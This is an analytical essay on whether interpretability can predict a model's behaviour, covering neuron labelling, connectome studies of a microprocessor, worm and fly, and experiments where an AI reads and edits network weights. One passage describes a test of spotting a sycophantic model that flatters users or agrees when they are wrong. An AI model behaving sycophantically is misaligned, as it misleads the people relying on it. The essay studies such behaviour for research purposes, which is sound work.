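People in this dispute conflate the claim that most neurons can be labeled accurately with the claim that these labels let someone predict what the model will do. The evidence for the first claim is now quite good, and it doesn't come only from Cammarata's audits.

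In 2024 the research lab Transluce published automatic descriptions of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One AI model proposed descriptions after seeing text that strongly activated a neuron, and another scored each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations. The scoring matters because a description can sound sensible but predict the activations poorly.

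Tigges and colleagues, whose paper is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, put their own descriptions through harder tests:

- An AI judge used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
- The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that it was possible to undo.
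- AI agents used the description to write new text, and it activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The comparison with random text is a fairly easy test, since almost any random passage differs from one about Colorado. Telling Colorado from Utah would be a better test of a neuron labelled "Colorado". The test on new text is more impressive, because the description had to work for passages written after the researchers came up with it.

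The 73 per cent figure comes closest to a test of behaviour, because it depends on how well the model predicts text, but it was measured with the rest of the model intact. To explain a whole ability, the descriptions would have to remain accurate enough when many neurons are replaced at once and the errors in one description feed into the next. The descriptions also work best for a neuron's strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues found that these activations have most of the influence, but they also found some neurons that really are polysemantic.

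A description of what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the same Llama model that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about who wrote a Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't explain what the two questions share. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, since the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's.

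In work published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were harder to locate, because they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong, though most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. These findings support Cammarata's view of individual neurons and Potts's view of how much work remains after naming them.

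Labels help somewhat to predict and change behaviour. Researchers at Transluce found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in a model. They also found small groups of neurons for the step from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. They did this without the substitute model that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace the same kind of reasoning from Dallas to Austin.

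In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them on safety problems. The neurons were generally better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. So the neurons' labels contain information about behaviour, but someone with a particular question and some examples can often do as well or better without them.

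The researchers had chosen all of these behaviours in advance. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares Goodfire's results with one of the field's founding papers, from 2021. The 2021 paper was motivated by the possibility that reverse-engineering language models might let researchers anticipate some of the new capabilities that people keep discovering years after training. Researchers base their descriptions of neurons on the text they happened to run, so the descriptions may miss an unknown ability that appears only on another kind of text.

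Even complete and correct labels for a network's parts would not show how the parts combine. In the nine-number network, changing the final weight can make the network perform a different task while the labels for its two hidden units remain correct.

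## What complete wiring diagrams of brains and chips predict

Brain scans may reveal little about abilities simply because scanners record so little of the brain. Olah thinks artificial networks are easier to read than brains mainly because researchers have complete access to them. Scientists have had complete or nearly complete wiring diagrams of a few other systems, including an early computer chip, a worm and a fruit fly. If missing data were the only problem with brains, those diagrams should have let scientists explain much of what these systems do.

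### Neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A group called Visual6502 had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) are connected. With that map, programmers could simulate every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run old video games.

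The chip makes a good test because engineers know how it works. It reads an instruction from memory, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers), and goes on to the next. Methods that work should lead towards a description like that.

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for only one or two of the games. Even a transistor that was necessary only for Donkey Kong is not specialised for that game. It belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and the games use these circuits differently while starting up. Knowing which transistors are necessary for these three games is therefore a poor guide to which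 would be necessary for a fourth.

Neuroscientists also describe a neuron by its tuning curve, a graph of how strongly it responds to different values of something, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike" and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the pixel that had just appeared on the screen. A few transistors spiked much more often at some brightnesses than at others. The researchers knew that the five transistors they show have no direct role in setting the brightness, and think the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

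To analyze the chip's wiring, the researchers used an algorithm that sorts the parts of a connectome into types by how they connect. It found groups of transistors with different jobs. Some store a value from one step to the next, others mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and others control access to three of the registers, where the chip keeps the numbers it is working on. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and knowing the groups didn't bring the researchers close to explaining how the chip processes information.

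Some of the results were correct. Analyzing all the transistors together revealed the chip's clock signal. Analyzing influence between regions showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but missed the accumulator's influence on the registers while the chip ran Pitfall. Someone who didn't already know the chip would have struggled to tell the correct findings from the misleading ones.

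Jonas and Kording already had all the data, so more wouldn't have helped, but a simpler task might have. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. Researchers can give a neural network a task like that, as Nanda and colleagues did when they trained one to do only modular addition.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, objects that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers designed each level of a computer so that people working on the other levels could ignore it, and the transistors were not designed with video games in mind. Learning, by contrast, gradually adjusts a whole brain or network to perform better. The essay suggests that this ties the parts more closely to things in the world, which would explain why some human neurons respond to one actress. This explanation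 is a guess, but interpretability researchers have found more meaningful units in trained networks than Jonas and Kording found in the chip.

The chip also differs from a trained network in where its information is stored. It reads each game from memory and would run any other program just as readily, so nobody could have learned from its transistors which games it plays. A trained network's knowledge is in its weights, so there is more to find by inspecting them.

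Jonas and Kording agree that generalising from chips to brains requires care, but they see little reason to think the same methods work better on brains. Their experiment is good evidence that these methods can produce convincing wrong answers even from perfect data, but much weaker evidence that nobody can understand a trained network.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, after about a decade of tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images, according to Kyllmann and Keesey's review *Connectomes* (2026). *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in the map, where it covers the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Earlier researchers had filled the gap by assuming that some neurons were typical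 of others.

Biologists have since used the map to work out circuits that link the worm's senses to its movements. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested the map much more broadly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

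The researchers simulated the same experiment on a computer to find out what responses the connectome predicts. A signal can take many routes between two neurons, so the simulation included all of them. The researchers took the strength of each connection from the connectome and used gene activity to estimate whether that connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

The predictions were partly right. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons without one, though a large share of the directly connected pairs showed no response. Pairs with large predicted responses also tended to have larger measured ones. But the simulation predicted the strength of the responses less accurately than assigning every pair the same average response would have. Its R² was below 0, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is the score for using the average.

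Wrong connection signs and strengths explain only part of the mismatch. When Randi and colleagues kept the wiring but fitted the signs and strengths to their own measurements, the agreement improved but was still poor.

Neurons also send signals outside the wiring by releasing chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three particular types of neuron. In real worms, all three responded strongly, but the responses were weak or absent in mutants that have trouble releasing neuropeptides.

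The comparison isn't an entirely fair test of the wiring diagram. Randi and colleagues used immobilised worms with genetic changes that made them less active, and some of the simulation's assumptions, such as those about timing, may be wrong. Even so, the best-known connectome in biology poorly predicted how signals travel in the animal.

### Predicting what a fly's neurons do

Researchers have predicted more from the wiring of the fruit fly *Drosophila* than from the worm's, although the fly has hundreds of times as many neurons. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial network with the same wiring as the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome gives the number of synapses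 (points of contact) in each connection, and gene activity indicates which connections excite and which inhibit. The connectome doesn't show how strong a single synapse is or how quickly each neuron reacts.

The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million if they hadn't known the wiring. They set the 734 numbers by training the network to detect motion in video clips.

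The training used no recordings from flies, so the researchers could check the networks' neurons against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond when the light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. Taken together, the ten best of the 50 trained networks matched the fly on this preference for all 32 neuron types in which biologists already knew it. They also matched the fly in T4 and T5, the two families of neurons that detect the direction of motion.

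Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. With the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the network's neurons still had the right brightness preferences but matched the fly's responses to direction poorly. A network trained with only a coarse map of which types connect to which also gave poor predictions.

The wiring and the training together did not determine every neuron's preferences. One kind of T4 neuron preferred upward motion in some of the 50 networks, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The correct preference is upward. Networks with that preference did best at the task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 for those that preferred downward motion. Knowing this one neuron's preferred direction was enough to identify the correct group of networks, which also had the correct preferences in two other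 types of neuron that feed into the T4 neuron.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the same problem in theory. They trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" that had the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. The shared wiring and task were often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's, according to a summary on World Wide, a site that hosts neuroscience talks. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity, and the theory can suggest which neurons to record.

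Lappalainen and colleagues also had to know what the circuit was for. They trained their network to detect motion because earlier research had shown that this part of the fly's brain does so. Once they knew this, the wiring helped them predict which neurons do what.

### Simulating the whole fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the fly's entire central brain, more than 125,000 neurons, without training it. The model's only adjustable number set the effect of one synapse. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs.

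They then used the simulation to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis when activated. It picked out 11 types, and 10 of them had that effect in live flies. So did 4 of the 95 types it had ruled out. The simulation was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. It is more impressive that the simulation found 10 of the 14 types that work, with only one false alarm.

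The simulation predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding, though not completely when the sugar signal is strong. Shiu and colleagues confirmed both points in live flies. The result contradicted earlier research, which had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. Someone inspecting an AI model would need to make predictions like this one.

Running the simulation was also more informative than looking at the connections. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses, but only the first group activated it strongly in the simulation, and the same was true in recordings from live flies. Three inhibitory neurons seem to cancel the second group's effect, although nobody had yet tested that in a fly.

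Overall, 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent excluding the 106 types in the proboscis test. The simulation did badly with some inhibitory neurons. All its neurons are silent until something activates them, so an inhibitory neuron may have nothing to inhibit. The simulation also missed the role of a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides, the same kind of signal that the worm's wiring diagram leaves out.

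Researchers have since made other predictions from the fly's wiring that held up, and Kyllmann and Keesey describe several of them. In 2025 a team simulating the fly's nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, found a circuit of three neurons that can produce the rhythm of walking. The simulation also suggested that a neuron called DNb08, whose role nobody had tested, would cause rhythmic leg movements. When the team activated it in live flies, the flies' legs moved rhythmically, though not as they do in walking. In 2026 another group used the wiring to predict a pathway that opens the fly's breathing holes during flight, then confirmed it by experiment.

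In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections between neurons in the fly's visual system to predict that certain neurons respond to the orientation of what the fly sees, as part of a circuit for recognising shapes. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, recordings published in 2025 confirmed the prediction for one group of these neurons.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tested another claim about the fly's wiring, that a network learns motion detection faster with it than with random wiring. The real wiring seemed much better at first, but both networks had started from values that suited it. With a fair start, the difference in error after five training steps fell from 0.18 to almost nothing. Dhiman compared the networks after only five and ten steps. The result doesn't affect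 the predictions about individual neurons.

Kyllmann and Keesey's verdict is that the connectome has been "necessary but rarely sufficient" for working out how a circuit computes.

### What changes with a network's weights

A trained network's weights supply most of what these connectomes lack.

| | Chip | Worm and fly | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and strengths of connections | Known | Partly estimated | Known |
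| How each part responds to its inputs | Known | Largely assumed | Known |
| Signals outside the wiring | None | Neuropeptides and others | None |
| Exact simulation | Possible | Not yet possible | Possible, by running the network |
| Overall design | Known | Partly known | Mostly unknown |

Lappalainen and colleagues measured how much connection strengths matter, using small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They tried to predict the activity of each network's neurons from its task and which neurons were connected. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 per cent did. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths, which an AI developer knows exactly, raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases.

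Much of the success with flies came from running a simulated brain, and a developer can run a neural network in the same way. Shiu and colleagues gave the simulation an input and recorded the output, much as testers do with a language model, then switched parts on and off to find out which ones mattered. Their results are good evidence for experimenting on a model with full access to its internals, but weaker evidence that someone could read its abilities from a list of connections. Seung's prediction comes closer to doing that.

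In most rows of the table, a trained network is like the chip. The last row is the important exception, because nobody wrote the network's overall design. Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, Lillicrap and Kording argue that there may be no version of it short enough for a person to grasp. They compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly, and any short list would leave out a lot that could improve a player's game.

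They expect systems with a broad range of abilities to be even harder to summarise than Go programs, because most of what such systems know comes from a complicated world. For example, nobody could work out from a few principles that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them. Networks that only classify photographs are already hard to compress below about 100,000 numbers, and people can't understand even the compressed versions.

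Useful predictions can be made without a compact explanation, though. Shiu and colleagues had no such explanation of the fly's brain, but they could still predict which neurons make the fly feed.

### Specialised brain regions

Lillicrap and Kording allow that real brains may be easier to understand than artificial networks, perhaps because brains are more modular. Arguably, brains are already easier to understand at the level of whole systems, even though their neurons are much harder to record. The substantia nigra, a small region involved in movement, does much the same job in the same place in everyone, and even in other species. Genes largely determine the long-range wiring before birth, and later learning mostly changes local connections. After a stroke, for instance, much of the recovery comes from tissue beside the damage.

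Medical scans are useful largely because of this regularity. Doctors can interpret a new patient's scan because earlier patients had the same regions in nearly the same places. Training doesn't give language models a shared layout like that. A function can be spread across many units and, like Olah's car detector, may end up somewhere else if developers retrain the model. A map of one model would work for every copy of it but might be of little use for the next model.

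But the division of labour in brains is only approximate. Jonas and Kording point out that very different cells sit side by side even in the first visual area of the cortex, and that specialists disagree about the borders between regions. Although the chip has clearly separate modules, the methods they tried still didn't explain how it works. Individual brains also differ. Kyllmann and Keesey report that most types of neuron are consistent from one fly to another, but that researchers couldn't reliably find about a third of the types from one fly's partial map in another fly's brain.

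## Whether an ability can be read from weights without running the model

Shiu and colleagues had to run their simulated fly brain to find out which neurons make a fly feed. Running a language model is easy by comparison, but each run covers only one input. Since the weights determine the model's output for every input, a program could in principle learn to describe what a model can do from its weights alone. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, asks why researchers don't simply train such a program, and notes that much of the work so far had aimed at two fairly modest targets, how well a network performs and what settings its developers used in training. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, remark that most deep learning research studies data, features and architectures, and that people usually see the weights as just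 the end product.

### Predicting accuracy from statistics

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small networks to classify pictures. All had the same design, with 4,970 weights each, but each was trained with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). The four tasks were recognising handwritten digits, house numbers, items of clothing and everyday objects. The researchers measured each network's accuracy on test pictures, then trained a separate program to predict that accuracy from the weights.

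The best predictor for the object-recognition networks was built from decision trees and used only summary statistics of the weights and biases. For each of the four layers, it received the mean, variance and five percentiles (from the lowest value to the highest) of the weights, and the same seven statistics for the biases, for a total of 56 numbers per network. It reached an R² of 0.984 on networks it hadn't seen. Seven numbers for the whole network were enough for an R² of 0.914.

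These statistics leave out which weight connects which units. The nine-number network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 has the final weights 1 and −2. Swapping them changes its four outputs from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, −2, −2, −3, but the two weights still have the same mean, variance and percentiles. A predictor that uses only the statistics must therefore give both networks the same score. It can still succeed because Unterthiner and colleagues test it only on weights produced by training, and training doesn't scramble a network's weights after it has learned its task. The predictor has learned which statistics successful training usually produces in networks of this kind, without learning how any of them recognises a cat.

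Many of the cases were probably easy, too. For three of the four tasks, the most common accuracy was around 10 per cent, which a network would get by guessing. Separating the networks that had learned something from those that had learned nothing would already explain much of the variation in accuracy.

The predictors carried over to other networks to some extent. A predictor trained on networks for one task could rank networks for another, and one trained on these tiny networks could rank much larger ones fairly well. But ranking networks by accuracy is easier than predicting the accuracy of each. The predictors also cover only accuracy at the task a network was trained for, so they can't be used to find out whether a digit-recognising network could also sort clothing. For a language model that can write poems, code and chemistry answers, it isn't clear which accuracy the predictor should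 predict.

Unterthiner and colleagues also point out how a predictor can look better than it is. An earlier study of a related problem had trained several networks with each combination of settings, changing only the random start. The variance among those near-copies was about a hundred times smaller than among networks in general. If some copies are used to build the predictor and others to test it, the predictor can score well just by matching near-copies.

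All this makes the approach hard to apply to the most capable language models. Each predictor learned from 15,000 networks with known accuracy, and nobody has 15,000 frontier models. A surprising new ability would also, almost by definition, be missing from the earlier models in the collection. Other researchers have found that more elaborate statistics of the weights correlate with the performance of large vision and language models. These statistics may give a rough measure of a model's overall quality, but they wouldn't show which abilities it has.

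### Naming a game from 17,000 numbers

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT tried a way of reading weights that doesn't require a collection of similar networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they gave networks to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, and asked it to work out what the networks did, repair them or write new ones. They concluded that Astra can tell what a network was trained to do "just by looking at the raw weights".

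That is true of some of their experiments. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) calls the summary misleading because it doesn't distinguish between experiments that used quite different techniques. Astra read raw numbers without tools only for networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For every language model, it could write and run Python code, and for the most famous result it could also run the model. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorts the same experiments by strength of evidence, which is possible because the MIT team released complete logs of all of them.

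| Task for Astra | Weights in the network | Code | Running the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a car controller | 172,000 | No | No, but one recorded failure | 0% to 100% success |
| Name the language a small text model learned | 7.2 million | Yes | No | Right for all 3 models |
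| Spot the sycophantic model | 270 million | Yes | No | 0 of 4 |
| Same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | In part | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 800 million | Yes | Yes | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 270M at maths | 270 million | Yes | Yes | 6.8% to at most 7.7% |

For the first experiment, the researchers trained four networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra received each network's weights as text and had to name the game in a single reply, without even a calculator. It named all four correctly and was 99 per cent confident about Breakout.

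Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, explains why this is easier than it sounds. Each square of the grid feeds the network through five input channels, and the prompt labelled them by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Every one of these inputs goes to 32 units in the first layer. To see how much the network uses an input, one can combine its 32 weights into a single number:

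strength = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

The arbitrary order of the units does not affect the result. Goedecke does the calculation in three lines of code and draws the strengths as a map of the grid. For Breakout, the strong squares in the "agent" channel lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. For Pac-Man, the strong squares for the moving objects trace the maze. He thinks most people could name at least three of the games from these maps, though a reader of his essay disagreed.

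The grid has 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 inputs, so 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights connect directly to a labelled square. This makes them about as easy to read as weights get, whereas nearly all the weights in a large language model connect one unlabelled layer to another.

Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, add another part of the explanation. They gave Astra the colour values of a small picture as one long list of numbers, with no hint of what it was or how wide it was. Astra correctly guessed that it was a playing card, probably the jack of spades, and did so again when they changed the width from 100 pixels to the less obvious 94. Astra is evidently good at finding pictures in lists of numbers, and the first layer of a game-playing network contains something close to a picture.

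Weaker models can also do some of this. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave the same prompts to a 17-gigabyte model on a laptop. It named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout with 72 to 88 per cent confidence, after 46 to 65 minutes on each. It hadn't finished Freeway when he published.

Naming a game also doesn't show how well a network plays it. A network that had learned where its paddle can move, but still missed the ball, would probably have much the same bottom row. Astra identified what the network was trained on and inferred the ability from that. This inference has little value for a developer, who chose the training and wants to know what abilities it produced.

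The shape experiment has a similar weakness. The networks were small diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in steps, and each drew one shape. Their last layer connects hidden units to pixels, so its weights are already nearly pictures of the shape. Astra gave the right name, but Maier noticed that it drew outlines, although the networks produce filled shapes.

The car controller is better evidence that Astra can understand raw weights. A simulated car had to back up before jumping over a strip, but it had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra saw the controller's weights and a recording of one failure, then changed 3.5 per cent of the weights, about 6,000 numbers, in a single reply. Afterwards, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. That result would be unlikely if Astra had badly misunderstood what those weights do. But it was one edit on one task, and the recording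 had already shown what was going wrong.

Astra could also write networks from scratch. Its Breakout network, produced in one reply without any practice games, scored 517 points, against 25 for a network that the researchers had trained for 500 million steps. Maier points out that Astra first designed a method (work out where the ball will land, then move the paddle there) and then turned it into weights. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 similarly started from templates of the ten digits and set 5,994 weights without any automatic fitting. The resulting networks recognised about 90 per cent of handwritten digits. Writing networks this way takes real skill, but the writer starts with a design for how the network works, which nobody has for a trained network.

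### From small networks to language models

The first language models Astra examined were three small ones that read text one character at a time. Takehi and colleagues removed the layers at both ends, so that none of the remaining weights was tied to a particular character, and asked Astra which of three languages each model had learned. Astra could analyse the weights with code but couldn't run the models. It was right in all six attempts, although it put its chances at only 48 to 62 per cent each time. If those estimates had been accurate, it would have been expected to get about three or four right.

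In the same experiment, Astra searched for copying heads, the attention heads that make a model repeat something from earlier in the text. Its lists exactly matched the heads found by measurement in all three models. Copying is a very simple ability, but this comes close to what a scan should do, which is to correctly predict where a mechanism is by examining a language model's weights. Maier adds that Astra used a method that human researchers had published for finding such heads. That method relied on existing knowledge of what copying looks like in the weights, which nobody has for an ability such as designing a toxin.

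The next test was harder and used a real pretrained model, Google's Gemma 3 270M. Astra had to pick out a version that was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users or flatter them even when they were wrong. Astra could analyze the weights with code but failed in all four attempts. The researchers then let it choose up to 16 texts and see the resulting attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on the others. It picked the right model in all three pairs.

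Guessing would get all three choices right one time in eight, so even the success is weak evidence. Attention patterns are also activations, so Astra was no longer working from the weights alone. In addition, sycophancy is a tendency, not an ability. Still, this was the study's only attempt to recognise from the weights alone how a pretrained language model behaves, and it failed on a model roughly ten thousand times smaller than Kimi K3.

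The difference between the two models has to be somewhere in their weights, so another reader, or Astra with more time, might still find it.

### A repair that needed test runs

Headlines about the study mostly covered Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba with roughly 800 million weights. In its optional thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 per cent of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and it scored 7.9 per cent.

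Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at maths without ordinary training. Astra had a Python session containing the weights and could run the model 50 times. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that each run could include hundreds of examples. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem.

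In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructs Astra's next steps from the logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing some useful reasoning and a looping version of the same reasoning. It ran all eight texts through the model, recorded the activations in the residual stream, and subtracted the average for the useful texts from the average for the looping ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction u in which the activations move when the model loops.

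Let wⱼ be the output vector of neuron j, the list of numbers it adds to the residual stream when it is active. The product u·wⱼ (multiply the two lists position by position and add up) measures how far that list points towards looping. Astra changed it as follows:

new wⱼ = wⱼ − α·(u·wⱼ)·u

With α = 1, the part that points along u disappears. With α = 6, a push of strength a towards looping becomes a push of 5a away from it. Astra found by trial and error that the stronger version worked better, and eventually applied it to 64 neurons in each of two layers. Each neuron's list has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

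Accuracy on practice problems rose from about 9 to 55 per cent, but reached only 12.5 per cent with an edit along a random direction. The MATH-500 score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent. Scores for following instructions and school maths problems also rose steeply.

Astra needed to run the model first to find the direction and then to choose the neurons and the strength. With 10 or 25 batches of test runs instead of 50, the edits raised the MATH-500 score to only 12.3 and 14.1 per cent, respectively. The weights were equally available in those attempts, so the extra runs probably explain the better result with 50, though each budget was tried only once and chance may have contributed.

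Wang and colleagues describe the whole procedure as activation steering, an established way of changing a model's behaviour by pushing its activations in a chosen direction. Goedecke likewise thinks a competent researcher would have done what Astra did. His account of what was wrong with Qwen is less reliable. He says it began to loop only after about 32,000 tokens and had solved every shorter problem, but its answers got that long because it was looping.

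Barry then replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints. It looks for one number vⱼ per neuron, which sets how much of u that neuron adds when it is active. For a token where the activations of a layer's neurons are h, the total push along u is v·h. The program requires a push away from looping at tokens inside a loop, and almost none at tokens where the reasoning is going well:

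v·h ≤ −δ at looping tokens

−ε ≤ v·h ≤ ε at productive tokens

No solution meets every constraint, so the program allows violations but penalizes them. Among the possible solutions, it selects the one with the smallest sum of |vⱼ|. This tends to make most of the vⱼ exactly zero, so the program also determines which neurons to edit. Astra had spent about eight hours choosing them, while the program was solved a couple of times, taking about a minute each time. The resulting edit changed about 16,300 weights, and the edited model scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 per cent for Astra's edit in the same test. When the direction came from a simple repetition detector instead of Astra's texts, the score was 47.8 per cent.

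Neither method found the fault by reading the weights. Astra's main contribution was finding the fault and a good direction. But Barry's version depends even more on running the model, because every constraint comes from activations he recorded while Qwen was working on problems.

### Removing an obstacle or adding an ability

Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen* (2026) reports a check on a sixfold rise in Qwen's maths score, which suggests that the model became better at maths. Someone ran the unedited model with thinking mode switched off, the makers' default setting. It scored between 44.0 and 51.7 per cent, depending on how one counts the answers, and only 6 of 2,000 answers reached the length limit.

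So Qwen could already solve about half of these problems before the edit, with thinking switched off. The MIT team agrees, and writes that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". They reply that switching off thinking raises the score without repairing the weights. That's fair, because the fault is real even if it affects only one mode, but repairing it is different from teaching the model mathematics.

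Gemma 3 270M, the comparison model, rarely loops, so there was no such obstacle to remove. Astra's edits raised its maths score only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent, a gain Astra described as "not established". Editing weights can add an ability, as ordinary training does all the time, but Astra didn't find an edit that did so here.

Syed (2026) studied the obstacle more closely in *A Bias in Disguise* by training only a small number of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers to other maths problems. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, training 140 well-chosen weights raised the thinking-mode score from 15.4 to 39.0 per cent. The training used no other model's solutions, so it probably didn't teach Qwen any new mathematics.

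Another of Syed's measurements supports this. Syed gave the unedited model the edited model's finished reasoning, up to the point where the edited model stopped to give its answer. In 94 per cent of cases, the unedited model also gave stopping there a probability above one half. The unedited model could recognise a finished solution but seldom reached one.

The choice of weights mattered less than the tiny percentages suggest. When Syed trained 1,398 weights at random positions, the score barely changed, at 16.3 per cent. But training 139,750 at random positions, slightly more than Astra changed, gave 43.4 per cent, about as good as well-chosen positions. So an edit of 0.016 per cent isn't small for this problem. This doesn't show that Astra could have changed any weights it liked, because Syed's method calculates a useful change for each weight, while Astra had to reason its way to one.

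One result is hard to explain as just "removing an obstacle". Syed added a half-strength version of the trained edit to Astra's edit, and the combination scored 62.2 per cent on MATH-500, about ten points better than Astra's edit alone and also better than the unedited model with thinking off. Syed tentatively suggests that Astra's edit improves the model's reasoning and the trained edit makes it stop once it's done. Perhaps the original weights could also reach 62 per cent with the right settings. Qwen's makers recommend a limit of 81,920 tokens for competition maths and more randomness in thinking mode than these tests allowed. Without a run under those conditions, it's hard to say how much of the gain is new.

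A model's score also depends on how many tokens it may use. In Syed's tests, the model with Astra's edit scored 6.7 per cent when it had to finish within 4,096 tokens and 52.1 per cent within 32,768, with the same weights. Anyone trying to read a model's maths ability from its weights therefore first has to specify a token limit.

Finding an obstacle by examining a model's internals is still useful to someone assessing the model, because it shows that the test score is too low, though not by how much. The researchers found Qwen's score of about 48 per cent by running the edited model; nobody had forecast it from the weights.

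### Predicting better than a random sample

The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, has a standard for judging whether an explanation can replace running a network. Someone given the weights and a description of the inputs must estimate the network's accuracy at least as well as they could by spending the same amount of computation on running it on random inputs. The explanation doesn't have to be understandable to a person, as long as a program can calculate the estimate from it.

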